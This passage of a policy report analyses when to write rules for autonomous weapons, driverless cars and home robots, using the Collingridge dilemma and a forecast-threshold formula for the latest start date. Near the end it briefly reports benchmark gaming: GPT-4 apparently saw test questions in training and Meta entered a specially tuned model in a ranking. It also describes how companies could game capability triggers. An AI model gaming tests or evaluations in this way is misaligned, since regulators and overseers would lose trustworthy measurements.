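| Factory robots | No humanoid workers before 2035 (made in 2025) | Dependable at narrow tasks; humanoids on trial | Handling varied objects reliably | Moderate | EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027; standard for balancing robots in draft |
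| Home robots | Able to run a household by about 2030 (made in 2025) | On sale, with remote operators | Handling unfamiliar objects and recovering from mistakes | High for laundry, very low for care | General product-safety law; Machinery Regulation may not apply |

The order in which robots became autonomous has little to do with how well they work. Drones that often miss have probably chosen their own targets in combat, while a humanoid that puts 96 per cent of brackets in the right container is still being trialled. The rules don't follow that order either, since driverless cars have the most detailed ones and autonomous weapons have no treaty of their own.

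### Why a crude weapon can come before a dependable home robot

Autonomy has come earlier where operating conditions are limited, where the robot hardly has to handle anything, or where its users accept errors. Comparing similar robots helps separate these causes. Attack drones and ground combat robots differ mainly in how hard it is for them to move around, while factory and home robots differ mainly in how varied the objects they handle are. A driverless car's mistakes are far more dangerous than a laundry robot's, yet driverless cars came first, probably because they don't have to handle anything. Five kinds of robot are too few to measure how much each cause contributes, and money and training data also matter.

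The error rate people will tolerate depends on how many robots are in use. A home robot that performs 200 steps a day and gets each right 99.9 per cent of the time makes a mistake about every five days. If one mistake in a hundred breaks something or hurts somebody, a household has an accident every 500 days, which some owners might accept. A million such robots would cause 2,000 accidents a day, which a regulator probably would not accept. An army, however, may welcome a cheap drone that finds a proper target on half its flights.

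Users may also accept errors because other people suffer from them. The owner of a home robot has to replace the plates it breaks, but an attack drone that picks the wrong target harms people who had no say in its use. Autonomous weapons can therefore come into use early, and the harm to others is also one reason they need rules early.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the difficulty of timing such rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive because companies, customers and armies depend on the technology. Russia pointed to the first problem in 2017 when it complained that there were no working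 samples of autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch pointed to the second in 2012 when it warned that countries become harder to persuade as they invest.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have since controlled many such risks fairly well. They did best where a technology caused harm in a familiar way, even if the technology itself was new. They also did well where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and built in several layers of protection, as in civil aviation.

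By this reasoning, lawmakers can write some rules for home robots without knowing when the robots will be able to do housework, because engineers already understand how a falling 70-kilogram machine injures people and how a motorised hand crushes fingers. Driverless taxis are run by a few large operators, which a regulator can inspect. Small armed drones are harder to regulate on both counts, since many groups can build them and much of the danger depends on how people choose to use them.

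Parson expects the most trouble with technologies that are hard to define, and AI is one of his examples. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew clumsy boundaries that researchers easily got around. A ban on "autonomous weapons" has the same weakness if a software update can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

### Rules that people can correct

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply once they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think better predictions would solve his dilemma. He called the cost of correcting a mistake the *control cost*. It tends to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units and expensive special infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

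Most robots do well on that test. A company can update or withdraw a fleet of taxis within days, and a small drone is cheap to replace. But Collingridge also thought that competition between companies or countries makes a technology harder to change, because rivals focus on improving one approach and stop looking at alternatives. This is a much more serious obstacle for weapons than for robot vacuum cleaners.

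Rules can also be hard to change, especially treaties, since amending one might need the consent of more than a hundred governments. Rules are easier to correct if they come in stages, have fixed review dates or include provisions that take effect when robots reach a measured level of capability.

*Staged rules* allow a technology a little at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model in which society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is. The best policy in the model is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. California's permits roughly follow this pattern, since a company starts with a few streets and applies for more.

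The EU phased in its Machinery Regulation differently. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisions on the independent bodies that assess machines have applied since 20 January 2024, three years before the main requirements. Baker McKenzie notes that manufacturers must follow the 2006 directive until the main requirements apply. This phasing gives the assessors time to prepare without leaving a gap in the law.

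*Review dates* oblige lawmakers to reconsider a rule even if nobody complains. The right interval depends on how fast the technology improves. The Machinery Regulation requires a review every four years after the first. If the time between a robot's rescues doubled every 20 months, as METR found for Tesla's driver assistance, it would grow about fivefold in four years. If it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest pace for software, it would grow about 10,000-fold, and four years between reviews would be far too long.

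*Triggers* start or tighten a rule when a machine reaches a measured level of performance. Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should start as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, though governments must set up the programmes beforehand. For robots, this would mean tying weapons rules to the first convincing demonstration and tying retraining for warehouse staff to employment figures.

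Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires", however. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a threshold means even as a system crosses it. California's permits avoid much of this problem because a driverless car stays off the road until the state accepts the company's evidence.

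A trigger also has to give enough warning. Suppose lawmakers want a rule in force before home robots can work for 1,000 hours between rescues, and they choose 10 hours as the trigger. Getting from 10 to 1,000 hours takes about 6.6 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling every 20 months but only two years at one every 3.6 months. Two years is too short to write something like the Machinery Regulation, but plenty to bring into force a law that parliament has already passed. Lawmakers should therefore write the rule first and use the trigger only to decide when it applies.

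### How to calculate the latest starting date

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes a simple method from weather forecasting for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast. If protection against bad weather costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, a person should pay for it whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 per cent.

The same reasoning works for a rule about robots, taking one year at a time. Let *C* be the cost of having the rule in force for a year, *H* the harm in a year when the robots are in use without it, and *p* the chance that they have arrived by then. With the rule, society pays *C* whether or not the robots have come. Without it, society loses *H* if they have come and nothing if they haven't, which averages *pH*. Having the rule is better if

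*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

The chance that the robots have arrived can only rise as time passes. The rule should therefore be in force from the date when that chance reaches *C*/*H*. If that date is *T* and the rule's lead time is *L*, then

latest starting date = *T* − *L*

The ratio *C*/*H* determines which percentile of the forecast to use. If a missing rule does ten times as much harm as a premature one, *T* is the date by which the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival. The median date is right only if a premature rule does half as much harm as a missing one. Many people in policy debates start from the median without stating that assumption.

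Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios from real decisions that depend on the weather. The ratio for gritting winter roads is 0.125, so the lorries should go out when the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. For fruit growers it is between 0.02 and 0.05. Ratios below a half seem normal when protection is cheap and damage is expensive.

One could object that a rule isn't wasted if the robots arrive, so *C* should count only if they don't. The expected cost of having the rule then falls to (1 − *p*)*C*, and the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *C* is a tenth of *H*, this lowers the threshold only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 9. The difference is larger if *C* and *H* are similar.

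According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), regulators often put off a decision until the evidence meets some standard of proof. The paper suggests that they may have to act earlier, on incomplete information. They can use the formula to decide how much evidence is enough. A 10 per cent chance can be enough to justify starting work on a rule, even though it would fall far short of proof in court.

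### A rule for home robots

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that by the start of 2029 a robot will be able to do most household chores without a remote operator. This is cautious compared with the forecast by Sergey Levine, the Berkeley roboticist, whose median date was about 2030. Suppose also that a missing rule would do ten times as much harm as a premature one, and that the new rule would take five years and nine months, as long as the Machinery Regulation took. Work on it should then have begun by about April 2023.

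Few people in 2023 could have known this, and Levine didn't give his forecast until 2025. But the method is still useful after the starting date has passed. A similar rule begun in December 2026 would apply from about September 2032. If lawmakers think the chance of such a robot will reach 10 per cent before then, they are already late in starting. They don't need a more exact forecast to decide this.

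The result also doesn't depend much on the assumed 10 per cent date. If that date were January 2032 instead of January 2029, the latest start would have been April 2026. Shortening the lead time would help more, as other recent rules show.

| If the rule took as long as | Lead time | Latest start for January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The EU Machinery Regulation | 5 years 9 months | April 2023 |
| Britain's permits for automated passenger services | 2 years 6 months | July 2026 |
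| The first parts of California's revised rules | 1 year | January 2028 |

Lawmakers who have missed the date for a complete law can still pass part of one in time. A duty to report injuries, or to tell buyers when a remote operator can see into their home, needs little new engineering and could plausibly be ready in a year. Detailed tests of how a robot handles a frail person would take longer, so lawmakers could put the simpler duties into effect while engineers work on the tests.

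### A protocol on autonomous weapons

For weapons, calculating forwards from the current talks is easier. Suppose the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopt a binding protocol in November 2028, when their expert group's present mandate ends. This assumption is optimistic because the parties haven't agreed that the result will be binding.

A protocol becomes binding only some time after diplomats adopt it. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It took effect on 30 July 1998, according to a Red Cross statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). Most of the intervening period of about two years and nine and a half months passed before the twentieth ratification, which started a fixed six-month wait.

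With the same delay, an autonomous-weapons protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in about September 2031, shortly before the 2012 forecast's range began in 2032. But if Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, the protocol would be five years late. For it to be in force by July 2026, the parties would have had to adopt it by September 2023, two months before they asked their experts to draft elements of an agreement. A treaty concluded by the UN Secretary-General's deadline, the end of 2026, would also be too late, since it would take effect in about October 2029.

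If autonomous weapons have already been used, *p* is 1 for first use, and it is more useful to forecast wide use, when armies would find it much harder to accept limits. One journalist estimates that hundreds or thousands of such drones could be operating within a few years, so it is hard to believe that the chance of wide use by September 2031 is below 10 per cent.

Governments could shorten the delay. If 20 of the more than 70 countries that support negotiations ratified a protocol within six months of its adoption, it could take effect in November 2029. Governments could also promise to follow it from the day they sign. Neither step would bind a country that refuses to join, but they would avoid most of the two-year wait for signatures and parliamentary votes that delayed the laser protocol.

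### Where the calculation can go wrong

The date of the first fully autonomous weapon varies by more than 30 years depending on the definition, and so does the latest date for starting work on rules. A sensible remedy is to forecast the event that causes the harm, which may come well before full autonomy. A walking robot can fall on a child on the day it is delivered, even if a remote operator does all the chores. For a rule about falls, the relevant event was the launch of household humanoids such as the Neo in October 2025. The date of full autonomy matters for other rules, such as one on whether a robot may look after somebody with no person on call.

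The lead time is also a forecast. California missed its legal deadline for rules on driverless cars by more than three years, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. Lawmakers who assume the technology will arrive early should therefore make a pessimistic estimate of how long their own work will take.

The formula applies only if the rule prevents all of the harm. A weapons protocol can't do that if rival states, the main users of the weapons, stay outside it. If a rule prevents a share *e* of the harm, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eH*). If *C* is a tenth of *H*, a protocol that prevented half of the harm would be worth having once the chance of arrival exceeded 20 per cent. A protocol that prevented less than a tenth wouldn't be worth having even if the weapons were certain to arrive.

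The cost *C* also depends on the rule. It could be very high for a country that gave up autonomous drones while its enemy kept them, but would usually be much lower if the country only limited the drones' targets and search area. This is another reason to prefer rules on use, since they can be worthwhile even if some rivals refuse to join. Favaro and colleagues add that arms control may become more attractive to the United States, Russia and China as their technology reaches similar levels, but warn that the time for preventive rules could soon run out.

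Forecasts can make this rivalry worse. Genus and Stirling summarise what Collingridge called a *hedging circle* in energy planning. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, and people then used more energy because it was available. Similarly, if each army buys autonomous weapons in case the other does, a forecast of an arms race may come true partly because both sides believed it.

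Nobody can measure *C* and *H* precisely. Palmer and Richardson say the loss may include human suffering, but their method still needs a number for it. Premature rules also have hidden harms. They can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A government can't learn these values through repetition, as a weather forecaster's customers can learn their costs over many winters, because it regulates the first home robots only once.

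A rough ratio is often enough, though. Suppose the forecast for home robots gives a 5 per cent chance by January 2028, 10 per cent by January 2029 and 20 per cent by January 2031. Whichever of these probabilities is the right threshold, the latest start date for a rule like the Machinery Regulation has already passed, because it falls between April 2022 and April 2025. People who disagree about the ratio by a factor of four can therefore still agree that work should start now.

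The method becomes useless if somebody sets *H* extremely high. If a missing rule were a thousand times worse than a premature one, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and no forecaster can say when the chance of a new kind of robot will pass that level. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore have to explain what harm they expect and how the rule would prevent it.

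The calculation also leaves out what people learn by waiting. A rule that forces companies to rebuild their factories is hard to undo, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But there is also a reason to act sooner, because deaths or an army's dependence on a weapon are hard to undo too. For most civilian robots, lawmakers can address both concerns by starting to draft rules early and leaving the expensive requirements until last.

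Developers can game a trigger, because a measurement becomes less reliable once money depends on it. The AI industry has already had this problem. Sarma and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a well-known test 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. They also report that the model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and different from the one it released.

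A robot maker could train its machine in the homes where it will be tested. A taxi company could improve its intervention rate by choosing easier streets. It could also tell its staff to wait longer before stepping in, which would improve the rate but make the cars more dangerous. If passing the threshold brought new duties instead of a permit, companies might keep an operator nominally in charge so that their robots never counted as autonomous.

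Independent testers can prevent some of this by choosing the homes or streets after the company has submitted its final software, and by using different ones for each test. Regulators can also compare the results with injury claims and recordings of every rescue after the robots go on sale. These checks would work poorly for weapons, because armies do their own tests and keep most of the results secret. A weapons treaty would therefore do better to limit targets, areas and search times from the start than to wait for a trigger that each army would measure for itself.
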